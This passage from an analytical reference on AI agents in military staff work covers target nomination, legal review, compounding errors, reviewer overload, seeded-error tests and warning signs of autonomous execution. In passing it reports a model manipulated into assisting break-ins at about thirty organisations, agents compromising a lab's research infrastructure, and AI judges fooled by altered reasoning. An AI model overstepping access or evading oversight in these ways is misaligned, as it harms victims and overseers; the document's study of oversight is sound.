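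A plan still depends on earlier work that agents may have done. Park and colleagues warn that a poor analysis of the battlefield leads to wrong predictions about the enemy, and then to plans that fail. Agents can also produce parts of a plan that work separately but conflict with each other. In an example from Richard and colleagues, separate agents plan supply, strikes and intelligence collection, but they assume different timetables and positions for the same forces. Human staffs would normally have a chance to discover the conflict while coordinating the parts, but not if an agent does the coordinating.

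### Legal and civilian-harm review

Military lawyers check proposed strikes against the law of war and the rules of engagement, and other specialists estimate the likely harm to civilians. An agent would search for protected sites, estimate who might be nearby and draft an opinion for the lawyer.

The pressure comes mainly from other parts of the staff. Canter warns that uneven automation leaves teams that depend on each other working at very different speeds. Ten lawyers on duty around the clock (an invented number) would have about 14 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day, but less than three at 5,000. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon added AI suppliers to its most secret networks without adding legal capacity to match. Their claim does not cover the lawyers who review strikes, but those lawyers could easily become the next bottleneck.

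Militaries are unlikely to delegate legal review to an agent in writing, because a fatal mistake is permanent and the law calls for judgement. No formula can settle how much civilian harm would be excessive for a particular military gain. But a lawyer may start approving opinions drafted by an agent, especially if they are well written and usually right.

The agent's role makes a large difference here. An agent that can only raise objections adds a check to the lawyer's own, but one that drafts approvals can replace the lawyer's reasoning. If the same model writes both the target file and the legal opinion, it may also make the same mistake in both.

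### Likeliest first and most consequential

The table applies the six criteria to all eleven functions. The ranking is this reference's own judgement and could change in a different war. A quiet headquarters might have time to review every sensor move, while a surrounded one might automate almost everything.

| Function | Loses value in | Items | Mistakes reversible? | Easy to check? | Straight to a machine? | Signature? | Exposure |
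|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor tasking | minutes | many | usually | fairly | yes | rarely | high, on paper |
| Cyber defence | seconds to hours | many | usually | sometimes | yes | varies | high, on paper |
| Intelligence fusion | minutes to days | many | until someone acts on them | no | yes | rarely | high, by either route |
| Target nomination | minutes to days | many | until the strike | no | often | yes | high, in practice |
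| Damage assessment | minutes to days | many | until someone acts on them | no | often | sometimes | high, in practice |
| Supply | hours to days | many | usually | yes | yes | for valuable stock | medium, on paper |
| Matching weapons to targets | minutes | many | until the strike | fairly | yes | yes | medium, in practice |
| Clearing airspace and fires | seconds to minutes | many in battle | until the shot | if positions are right | yes | yes | medium, in practice |
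| Legal and civilian-harm review | minutes to days | many | until the strike | no | rarely | yes | medium, in practice |
| Short orders | minutes to hours | some | until units move | sometimes | sometimes | yes | medium, in practice |
| Campaign planning | weeks | few | often | slowly | rarely | yes | low |

Agents will probably receive written authority first in sensor tasking, routine cyber defence and supply. These are sensible places to start, because a commander can set limits and most mistakes cause delays rather than loss of life.

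Target nomination and damage assessment are more consequential. Nomination determines which places an officer considers attacking. Damage assessment determines which of those places go back on the target list and whether the force believes its methods work. Neither task includes ordering a strike, so agents could do almost all of both without breaking the promise that a person makes the final decision.

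A commander cannot easily delegate the harmless functions and carefully review only the others if an agent's harmless action supplies the evidence for a dangerous one.

### Three agents and a farmhouse

Take the earlier lorry again. Suppose one lorry in ten in the area carries rockets, so the odds are 1 to 9. A camera sees this one leave a suspected rocket store. If rocket lorries are three times as likely as other lorries to do that, the odds become 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance. (All these figures are invented.)

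The first agent moves the drone from the bridge to follow the lorry. A 25% chance that it is a rocket lorry is enough to justify the move, since a wasted flight does little harm. The agent logs its reason as "suspected rocket lorry".

The second agent combines the reports. The drone's footage shows the lorry stopping at a farmhouse, where men unload long boxes. The boxes could just as well hold pipes, so they should not change the odds. But the agent finds the log entry and treats it as a separate report that the lorry carries rockets. It multiplies the odds by three again, which gives 9 to 9, or 50%.

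The third agent ranks targets. It reads the combined report and also finds the original camera alert, which it counts as further support. The odds rise to 27 to 9, or 75%.

| Step | What the record now says | Recorded chance | Chance on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent moves the drone | suspected rocket lorry | 25% | 25% |
| An agent combines the reports | probable rocket lorry at farmhouse | 50% | 25% |
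| An agent ranks the target | rocket store, three sources | 75% | 25% |

The officer sees only the last screen, which shows a clear picture of the farmhouse and a figure of 75%. It lists three sources (the camera, the drone and the combined report), but all the evidence for rockets comes from a single lorry leaving a building.

Richard and colleagues write that this kind of error gains authority from each agent that relays it. In another example, an agent passes its inferences to the next watch along with its observations, and the officer taking over can't tell them apart. They arrived at these scenarios by reasoning and haven't tested them. The studies they review suggest that whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. In the camera example, the chance would have stayed at 25% only if the second and third agents had both traced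 their reports back to the camera.

The officer could do the same if the screen let her open each source and she had time to compare them. A label such as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's would show her that a machine had produced a report, but not necessarily that two reports relied on the same camera. The agency generates those labels automatically, according to Breaking Defense, so a label can be no more accurate than the information recorded about the product.

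By sending the drone to this farmhouse, the first agent also affected which places the third agent can rank. The third agent now has detailed footage of the farmhouse, but men may be unloading long boxes at five other farms that no sensor covers.

If the officer approves the strike, a fourth agent may compare the images afterwards and report a destroyed rocket store. The lack of an explosion when the building collapsed should have raised doubts about the rockets, but the agent was looking for roof damage. The camera alert is now recorded as a confirmed success, so the next lorry to leave the same building will start with a higher score.

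## Can a staff keep up without giving up real review?

A staff can keep up to some extent without giving up real review. If it sets limits on its agents in advance and saves its officers' time for the most serious decisions, it can move much faster than a staff without agents and still review those decisions properly. Every way of doing this requires more people, slows the staff down or misses some targets, and under enough pressure officers may go back to approving things without reading them.

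### More reviewers

The staff in the earlier example would need 60 review posts instead of six to give 2,400 items a day the attention that 240 used to get. Some of the reviewers could come from the staff whose preparation work the agents have taken over. They would need training, because finding the flaw in a finished file is a different skill from writing the file.

Skill only partly makes up for a lack of time. Richard and colleagues cite studies of people who remotely supervise machines such as autonomous ships. When something went wrong, how well they took over depended heavily on how much time they had, often more than on their experience.

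Putting two officers on each item may also help less than expected. Suppose each catches 60% of bad files. If they work independently, they catch 84% between them, because both miss only 16%. If they read the same summary on the same screen, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and each may sign more readily because the other has to sign too. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, sees people rely on software checks in the same way, and calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

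### Limits agreed in advance

A commander can also make some of the judgements before the fighting starts. Burak Oktenli, who researches the control of autonomous systems, proposes in an article for the Modern War Institute that software outside the model should decide whether an action is authorised. An enemy who deceived the model would still have to get past that software. He cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers persuaded a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into about thirty organisations.

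Oktenli also proposes that, before a high-stakes action, the system wait for a set time and abort unless a person has authorised it. If 60 taskings arrive in an hour and an officer can read 20 properly, the other 40 lapse instead of going ahead unread. The staff then misses 40 chances to act, some of them important. An officer who watches targets escape while she reads will be tempted to approve all 60, and the software can't detect whether she has thought about them.

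Under his scheme, an agent could collect more sensor data on its own, but a person would have to authorise a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. He acknowledges that checking each action separately can miss harm that builds up over a sequence. In the farmhouse example, moving the drone, combining the reports and ranking the target would each pass as harmless. A commander could close that gap by requiring a person to open the original reports before any building goes on the target list, but this would use up much of the time the agents saved.

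Some limits are too vague for software to enforce. The checking programs that Richard and colleagues describe can enforce a rule precise enough for engineers to verify, such as "no drone leaves this area", but not a goal in ordinary language, such as "support the main attack".

Agents may also get around the software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Oktenli suggests anchoring the check in hardware that the AI does not control.

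### Close review of a few, samples of the rest

The six posts provide about 6,050 minutes of review a day. If officers spend 40 minutes on each of the 100 most serious items, they have about 2,050 minutes left for the other 2,300 items. That is enough to examine a random sample of 120 for 17 minutes each.

Such a sample works well for measuring the agents' error rate. If 300 randomly chosen items contain no mistakes, the staff can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, since a true rate of 1% would produce 300 clean items only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean items, or 25 days at 120 a day. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release, so the staff might finish measuring one agent just as its replacement arrives.

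Sampling is a poor way to stop a particular mistake. If one serious item ends up among the 2,300 routine ones, there is about a 95% chance that nobody examines it. Richard and colleagues' two unit reassignments show how this could happen. A reviewer who treats both as the same type of order and samples only one may check the maintenance unit's reassignment and miss the one that removes the main attack's screen.

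So it matters a great deal who sorts the items. If an agent does it, the agent decides what the officers will think about. The agent also decides this if officers are called only when it reports low confidence, and its confidence can be wrong. The agent that ranked the farmhouse reported a 75% chance of rockets when the evidence supported 25%.

### A second agent as checker

A second agent can read everything the first one produces, and software companies already rely heavily on such checks. Richard and colleagues cite work in which AI judges that gathered their own evidence were nearly as reliable as humans on software tasks.

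Other studies they cite are less encouraging. In a benchmark annotated by experts, no AI judge did well on every type of task. Judges changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. When researchers changed an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90%. An enemy who could influence what an agent writes might therefore fool the judge too. Richard and colleagues consider these judges better suited to exploration and deciding what needs attention than to certifying that an agent works.

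The checker may also share the first agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent gets one file in 100 wrong and the checker catches 90% of mistakes. If their errors are independent, one file in 1,000 gets through with a mistake. If half the mistakes come from an outdated database that both agents use, the checker catches none of those and 90% of the rest. It then catches only 45% of mistakes overall, and 5.5 files in 1,000 get through with one.

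Buying the two agents from different suppliers helps with flaws in the models, but both will still treat a school as a barracks if the database lists it as one. Davidovic also notes that a person who relies on the checker is judging the agents' performance rather than the target. A checker that can object but not approve avoids some of these problems, but it also raises false alarms, which staff may learn to ignore.

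### A slow final step

Planners have long wanted to speed up the early steps and leave the last step to a person. *Expediting the targeting process responsibly using artificial intelligence* (Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, 2022) reserved the final verification and authorisation of a fire mission for humans. Talbert asks how to stop that step from becoming a formality.

He is most worried about what he calls the triage trap, in which software decides which options reach the commander at all. In automation bias, a commander sees several targets and gives too much weight to the machine's favourite. In the triage trap she sees only one. Talbert proposes three guardrails:

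- Separate the person who finds a target from the person who approves the strike. American dynamic targeting mostly works this way already. Small units could use a short break or a second check instead.
- Hide the machine's confidence until the analyst has recorded a judgement, so that a figure such as 95% doesn't settle the matter before she has thought about it.
- Require the approver to give a one-sentence reason why this target meets the criteria at this moment. If she can't, the strike waits.

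He admits that separating the roles takes people and time, that officers under pressure will find workarounds, and that giving a required reason can become a formality. An agent could also draft the officer's reason for her.

Even with the confidence figure hidden, the analyst still sees the recommendation. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, an AI's disagreement was enough to change most people's minds. Investigators could at least use the recorded judgements to see how often analysts changed their minds after the AI disagreed.

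Requiring a reason looks the most useful of the three for old target files. An officer at Central Command who had to explain why the site in Minab was a valid target that day might have asked how old the intelligence was. Talbert also wants questioning a target to be as easy as approving it. Busy officers will approve a target if approval takes one click and a challenge takes five.

None of this brings back an option the software has already discarded. Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI monitored hotel cameras for a man who left by a side exit, wearing a simple disguise and keeping his head down. The AI ranked that camera below others with more confident matches. After another sensor suggested he had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. A careful approver at the end of the process could not have caught the mistake, because nobody had proposed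 the man to her. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to require systems to show competing explanations and alternative targets, even when this takes longer.

He would relax the guardrails for missile defence and keep them for deliberate strikes, where a mistake could be illegal or widen the war. The hard cases lie in between, such as a rocket crew that will leave in eight minutes when the review takes ten. A commander who insists on the review will lose that target. INSS's *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the US National Defense University, argues that human commanders are valuable partly because they can adjust the pace.

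Commanders will slow down only if their superiors accept the consequences. According to The Cove, published Australian doctrine does not yet include a standard for commanders when an AI has written the recommendation and the whole cycle takes less than 90 seconds. Without one, an officer who takes ten minutes has little to point to when asked why the target escaped. Talbert says that no interface can protect judgement if the institution punishes people for exercising it. The Pentagon's monthly reports on cycle time reward speed instead.

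### What testing can support

If tests could show that an agent was reliable enough, a staff could safely review less. Richard and colleagues drew 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and found eight assumptions behind the practices, all of which agents weaken.

| Testers assume that... | But an agent... |
|---|---|
| they can sort its behaviour into types and sample each | puts together new sequences of actions |
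| they know what inputs it will receive | chooses which sources to read |
| it connects to a fixed set of systems | may gain tools and partner agents later |
| they can repeat a trial | may take a different path after one small variation |
| results hold until someone changes the system | changes as its memory fills up |
| its objective stays the same | reorders its goals as events unfold |
| tests of the parts predict the whole | responds to text that other agents make up as they go |
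| an operator can supervise it | may act too fast and unpredictably to follow |

Even sound test results may not show how an agent will behave on the battlefield, because the agent can change after testing. Suppose an agent passes 500 trials in June. By September it has three months of memories and access to another database. No one has changed the model, so nothing triggers a new test, even though the June results describe a somewhat different agent.

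Testing the parts separately can mislead even more, because two safe components can make an unsafe system. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two models that each complied with less than 3% of malicious requests. An attacker who used both together got unsafe outputs 43% of the time. The attacker combined the models deliberately to cause harm, which a headquarters would not do.

Despite these problems, tests can support narrow claims about an agent. A tester could support a claim that an agent moves unarmed drones within one area, that separate software blocks it from leaving that area, and that its choices vary by a measured amount when it repeats the same task. The tester would have to examine the agent's steps as well as its final answer, since an agent can reach an acceptable result by an unsafe route. No known set of tests can support a claim as broad as "This agent is a reliable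 staff officer."

The evidence would also need an expiry date and someone responsible for renewing it. One way to check for drift is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as originally tested, give it some of the same live inputs, and compare its outputs with the working agent's. Makers of self-driving cars already define the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself, but such limits are much harder to define for a war because there is an enemy.

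Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from how agents and tests operate, and ran no trials of their own. Their study is good evidence that the public record doesn't support broad assurances. It is weaker evidence that nobody could support them, since classified programmes may have better methods.

Narrow claims require a lot of testing, because each covers only one role and may no longer hold when the model changes. The Senate committee's draft that Liang describes would give the Pentagon's operational test office more of this work, but the proposed budget cut would leave the office only a third of its money.

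### Unreliability as a brake

Agents still fail often enough to discourage many staffs from leaving them unsupervised. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of one kind of complex coding task. According to Help Net Security's account of an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

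AI research differs from staff work, so these figures are only a rough guide. But an officer who has to redo half of an agent's drafts will keep reading them, and her commander has little to gain by removing her from the review.

Bad drafts are also hard to predict. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A staff therefore can't safely assume an agent will get the easy items right.

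This brake is weakening quickly. OpenAI's figure doubled from 23% in March to 46%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track are also getting harder to measure, so a staff may not know how good its agent is when it decides how much of the agent's work to read.

When agents improve, reviewers can miss more mistakes for a while, because people pay less attention to a system that usually works. The table shows how this could happen with 100 drafts, though only the 46% is a real figure.

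| Good drafts | Bad drafts | Share of bad drafts the officer catches | Bad drafts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 54 | 95% | 2.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 99 | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |

With these numbers, the most bad drafts get past the officer when the agent is right 90% of the time, because she relaxes even though one draft in ten is still wrong. The fewest get past her with the best agent, but if the staff responds by giving that agent ten times as much work, the number rises from 0.9 to nine.

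Unreliability slows delegation only when people notice the failures. A target file that lists the wrong building may look as good as a correct one, so a staff could come to trust an agent that is often wrong.

### Commanding agents as subordinates

Nichols thinks the Pentagon should command agents as subordinates rather than keep treating them as tools. Armed forces already have a method for this, called mission command. The commander says what she wants to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how to do it, even when they have lost contact with her. She doesn't approve each step, so her review time no longer limits the pace.

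Nichols bases this partly on his hobby of running dozens of agents in his basement that search for underpriced computer hardware and buy it within limits he has set. He concedes that this experience doesn't carry over to combat, and that when his agents fail he loses only his own money.

He proposes about six trial units for the military, each running real missions for a year with a staff of ten people and the rest agents. The ten would include a commander, a lawyer who sets boundaries before each mission, and an officer who certifies the agents. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. They would record every mission order, agent tasking and human intervention, and count the taskings that no person wrote.

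This would be written delegation, which has an advantage over a review that exists only in name because a commander can see it and withdraw it.

But a human subordinate who receives authority also becomes answerable for using it. Nichols himself says an agent doesn't, which has "no career to end" and in law no guilty mind. The commander must answer for everything, including orders one agent gave another. Nichols accepts this and thinks it is why agents need commanders. Holding the commander responsible settles whom to blame, but it doesn't make the agent more careful. A lieutenant who doubts an order may check it because he will have to explain himself later, and the commander relies on that when she lets him work unsupervised.

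A commander also relies on shared training. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* quotes US Army doctrine that mission command needs "mutual trust and shared understanding", and adds that everyone who makes decisions must share a common ethos. An agent can often act sensibly on a written intent without any of this, but the commander would discover the limits of its understanding only through tests or mistakes. INSS rejects agents as the main drivers of military command and control, and prefers a model in which they work alongside people.

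Agents can also all fail in the same way. Nichols points out that a thousand agents may run on the same model, whereas one soldier's bad day doesn't affect a thousand others. He would certify agents for particular tasks and retest them after changes. Richard and colleagues think testing can support similarly narrow claims. That might justify commanding an agent that moves drones within a set area, but not treating it as a general-purpose officer, and mission command is most useful when something happens that nobody planned for.

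## What early signs would show that agents are being left to execute?

The clearest sign would be a switch to letting an agent's output take effect unless somebody stops it. Earlier signs, such as officers spending less time on each file or catching fewer planted mistakes, would appear mostly in a headquarters' own records. Outsiders can read doctrine, contracts and budgets, but these show more about a force's plans than about what its officers do when they are busy.

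Almost every sign can also have an innocent cause. A staff may drop a review step because it no longer has time for it, or because the step never caught anything. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem. It proposes 14 measures of how far AI companies have handed their own research over to AI, and recommends reading them together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while the defects in its work also increase, that is more worrying than either change alone.

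### Signs inside a headquarters

| Sign | What it would show | How to measure it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More items per reviewer | officers have less time for each | items ÷ reviewers on duty, hour by hour | the extra items are simple |
| Shorter review times | officers skim | time from opening a file to approving it | a clearer layout or familiar items |
| Fewer rejections and edits | officers accept whatever arrives | share that officers reject or change, with reasons | the agent has improved |
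| Approval in batches | nobody judges single items | items per approval | the items belong together |
| Merged signatures | one person does two people's checks | different names on each order | both people were checking the same thing |
| Fewer review steps | a check has disappeared | compare the log with last year's procedure | the step caught nothing |
| New write access | an agent can change things by itself | monthly list of each agent's permissions | it corrects harmless records |
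| Silence counts as consent | outputs take effect unread | share that takes effect before any person responds | a commander chose this for cheap, reversible actions |

Review times are easier to interpret alongside approval rates. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether people take longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. If they don't, their attention may be fading.

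Average review times can hide rushed approvals. If an officer approves nine files in ten seconds each and leaves the tenth open for 58 minutes while she has lunch, her average is about six minutes. Her median is ten seconds, which describes her work much better. Records of each review time would also have been better evidence than interviews about the 20-second checks of Lavender's targets.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose recording whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. In the farmhouse example, the officer had to open all three sources to discover that the evidence came from a single camera. A headquarters could count the approved target files in which the officer opened at least one original report. It should leave out routine items such as fuel deliveries, for which a summary may be enough.

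Officers' own reports of how carefully they review cannot replace these records. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

Asking for fewer approvals can improve review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a program that asks a person to approve five actions with one that asks about hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person is tired and ready to approve a malicious one too. Beyond some point, asking about more actions makes the system less safe. A staff that cuts its approvals from 300 to 50 may therefore be improving its review, if it still checks the 50 actions that most need it.

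Batches can help for a similar reason. An officer who sees six related taskings together may notice that two of them need the same drone. A useful measure is how often officers remove or change an item before they approve the rest. If they approve 200 batches in a row without changing anything, batching is probably only making approval faster.

Merging two signatures is more worrying when they covered different jobs, such as finding and approving, which Talbert wants to keep separate, than when two officers were both checking the same grid reference.

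Some checks can disappear without any change to the written procedure. When an agent does the coordinating, as in the example from Richard and colleagues, officers lose the conversations in which they checked each other's plans. An inspector comparing the old and new procedures would miss this loss, but might notice it by counting the questions that staff sections ask each other.

People may also approve fewer individual steps because they rely more on interrupting the agent, as experienced Claude Code users did. A headquarters should therefore record both how often officers reject an action beforehand and how often they stop or reverse one they have approved.

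Whether an agent can change records is easier to check than whether the people reviewing its work are paying attention. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies keep a list of the actions their AI may take at each level of human approval, including none, and rank this among the easiest of their oversight measures to start with. Such a list would be harder to keep for agents that military staff build for themselves, because nobody has a complete record of which agents exist. The logs of the live databases would be a better source, since they show which accounts have changed a record.

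Users can also expand an agent's permissions through many small choices. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let the agent run some commands without asking. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, and the share of users who had them was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these users probably just wanted fewer interruptions.

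### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose a headquarters has the following record of its target nominations. The figures are invented. A nomination is sound if a team with plenty of time would have approved it.

| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations a day | 100 | 600 |
| Sound | 85 (85%) | 570 (95%) |
| Unsound | 15 | 30 |
| Officers approve | 86 (86%) | 591 (98.5%) |
| Officers reject | 14 | 9 |
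| Unsound nominations approved | at least 1 | at least 21 |
| Planted errors caught during the month | 18 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The unsound share of the agents' nominations has fallen from 15% to 5%, and better agents should raise the approval rate. But in month 6 officers approve 591 nominations a day when only 570 are sound, so they approve at least 21 unsound ones a day even if every rejection is correct. In month 1 they approved 86 when 85 were sound, so the minimum was one a day.

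Taking the minimum in both months, the unsound share of the approved list rises from 1.2% to 3.6%, even though the agents have become better. If the number of reviewers has stayed the same, each nomination also gets a sixth of the review time it used to get.

The approval rate in month 6 would be the same if the officers had reviewed perfectly, approving 591 sound nominations and rejecting the nine bad ones. To tell whether they did, somebody has to find out how many nominations were sound, and a log of approvals doesn't contain that information.

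A separate team could estimate the share of nominations that are sound by examining a random sample without time pressure. If the team checks 120 nominations and finds 114 sound, its estimate is 95%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The minimum number of unsound nominations that get through each day is 21 if the share is 95%, three if it is 98%, and 57 if it is 89%. A sample of 120 would therefore be enough to show that unsound nominations were getting through, but not roughly how many.

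Chan and colleagues propose a similar measure for companies, the share of AI outputs found to have defects, broken down by how much oversight each output received. They expect it to take more effort than their other measures of oversight. It would be even harder for a military, because a defect in a target file may be discovered only years later, if at all.

### The seeded-error test

A seeded-error test measures reviewers' attention more directly. The staff plants known mistakes among the agents' outputs and counts how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call the planted mistakes canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, a different task or more training.

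Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers who were supervising Claude Code. Partway through each session, the test replaced the on-screen text of one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) caught the command. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

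Officers reviewing targets would probably do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and knew nobody could die if they clicked the wrong button. Anthropic was also making a case for asking users less often. But the decline within a session is a useful warning, because a headquarters that planted all its errors at the start of a shift would overestimate how many its officers catch later.

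A test in a headquarters could work like this:

- Experienced staff write mistakes that resemble real ones, such as an old satellite image, the wrong unit, or a summary that leaves out a report of a family moving in.
- Software mixes them with genuine items at random times, including the busiest hours.
- A separate program knows which items are false and removes them before any order goes out, whatever the officer decides.
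- The log records whether she caught the mistake, how long she took and which reports she opened.

The third step matters most, because a planted target that escaped the test could get somebody killed. Planting the errors in exercises would be safer, but officers who know that nothing real is at stake may not read as they normally would. A staff could start with supply orders, where an escaped error would send a lorry to the wrong depot.

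The test also needs some sound nominations that look unusual. Otherwise an officer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything unusual, even though doing so would block good work in practice.

Twenty planted errors a month is a small sample. In the invented record, the 95% confidence interval for the officers' true catch rate is 68% to 99% in month 1 and 15% to 59% in month 6. The intervals don't overlap, and if the officers were as attentive as before, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. A fall from 18 errors caught to 15 would be much weaker evidence that attention had declined, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten.

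These calculations assume the errors are independent. If ten of the 20 happened to go to one exhausted officer, the result would be weak evidence about her colleagues. Planting 200 errors a month, or about seven a day, would spread them more evenly and narrow the range for month 6 to about seven percentage points either side of 35%. It would also take review time, which the staff is already short of.

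Officers rejected only nine nominations a day in month 6, so they can't have caught more than nine of the 30 unsound ones. That is 30% at most, close to the 35% of planted errors they caught, which supports the test result.

Results may get less reliable once people know about the test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Officers who lose a promotion over missed errors may learn to recognise the planted errors, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding real mistakes.

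### Signs from outside

| Sign | What it would show | How to measure it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs in doctrine | agents may start actions while people monitor | compare who "initiates" and who "approves" in successive editions | the action is only a database search |
| Contract terms | the buyer wants agents that can act | look for write access, response times and approval settings | the buyer wants the option but has no plan to use it |
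| Staffing cuts | fewer people can review | reviewers' posts compared with the agents' output | the posts were for preparation that agents now do |
| Test budgets | the force doesn't know how often agents fail | test money per system in use | another office has taken over the tests |
| Exercise reports | commanders care more about speed than review | count the reports that give review times and rejections | speed is easier to explain to the press |
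| Accident inquiries | somebody approved a file without judging it | how long the file was open and what the approver read | she read it carefully, but the data were wrong |

Verbs have to be read in context, as with the ambiguous "initiates actions" in the April 2026 targeting doctrine. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the legislation the new command needs. Here "delegate" refers to giving powers to a drone headquarters that a four-star officer will lead, not to what a machine may do without approval.

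Contracts may be more informative, because a supplier has to know what to build. An agent that drafts taskings needs only read access to the live system. If a solicitation requires the agent to send taskings within five seconds, few officers could review each one first. A five-second limit on drafting would still let the officer take as long as she wanted to review the draft.

Chan and colleagues think outsiders can estimate how many researchers an AI company has, and staff numbers are public for some military organisations. But a headcount measures the capacity for oversight, not how much takes place, since an army could keep all its target reviewers and still give them six times as many files.

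A force may also need fewer reviewers because its agents have improved in a way that accuracy figures barely reflect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Switching from the first to the second would justify about a quarter less review.

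The Cyber Protection Team of agents that DefenseScoop reported is an early example of a staffing sign. While people still decide what the agents may do, filling a team with them is by itself only weak evidence that they are being left to execute. The evidence would be stronger if later versions of the team also had no human posts for supervising the agents.

Some exercise reports give more evidence than others that staff reviewed the AI's work. The three captains at Fort Polk listed mistakes that their section chiefs had found in an AI draft, which is good evidence that somebody read it. If a report only praises faster planning, readers can't tell whether anyone checked the drafts. Exercises would be most useful if organizers planted errors and published how many the staff caught at normal and at high tempo.

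Accident investigators can answer questions that no other public source can, because they can compel people to hand over logs and explain their actions. Their findings are also the last to arrive, as the long wait for the Minab inquiry shows.

### Which signs would come first

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* warns that agents can overwhelm their reviewers long before any particular failure gets through. Signs of overload should therefore appear well before an accident. Nobody has measured the order in which these signs appear in a headquarters, so the order below is a judgement about how the process would probably unfold.

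| When | Signs | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Before agents arrive | contract terms, test budgets, exercise reports | some of it |
| First weeks | more items per reviewer, new write access | occasional totals of targets |
| Weeks to months | shorter reviews, fewer edits and rejections, more missed planted errors | almost nothing |
| Months | batches, merged signatures, fewer review steps | only what a force chooses to describe |
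| The crossing | outputs take effect by default | only if somebody announces it |
| Afterwards | staffing cuts, accident inquiries | a good deal, but late |

Doctrine could appear at almost any point in this order. The new targeting manual may describe habits that some staffs already had and others will first learn from it. Written delegation can also happen without the signs in the middle of the table. A commander who lets an agent move drones may switch the default in the first week, before anyone has had time to become careless.

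The change of default marks the crossing into autonomous execution because nominations can then take effect without anyone acting. At 600 nominations a day, about 25 arrive each hour. If every officer in month 6 left the room for an hour, those 25 would still be waiting when they came back, whereas most would have taken effect if silence counted as consent after ten minutes. The change also has a date and appears in the system's settings, so an inspector can find it without guessing how carefully anyone was reading.

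Officers can stop judging what they approve before that date. The staff in month 6 misses about two planted errors in three, so it has already delegated much of its judgment in practice. But officers may gradually stop reviewing carefully and later resume, for instance when a quiet week gives them time to read. The seeded-error test is the best way to detect this lapse, though it can't identify a particular day when it began.

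By the summer of 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. On 14 August, Anthropic began making automatic approval the default for new sessions on several plans, with a second program blocking actions it classifies as dangerous. Enterprise customers initially had to opt in.

Using a blocking program instead of asking the user may well have made Claude Code safer. The program caught 89% of the planted commands, against 13.6% for people. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had let through. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A headquarters could copy that rule, so that an agent needs approval again when its proposals start to look strange.

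However, software can recognise a clearly dangerous command from its text, whereas a file that names the wrong farmhouse may contain nothing suspicious. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Some users may have wanted a different plan, but the difference suggests that people are more willing to disagree with a whole plan than with a step late in it.

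### What is already public

Several of the signs that outsiders can observe have already appeared in the United States. Journalists have reported on the doctrine's wording and on plans for teams of cyber agents. The Pentagon requires AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models, and its budget request would cut funding for operational testing. The move to autonomous execution is itself public in one narrow field, where the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency sends out some machine-made intelligence by default. None of this shows that a staff agent can order a strike, or even move a drone, without approval.

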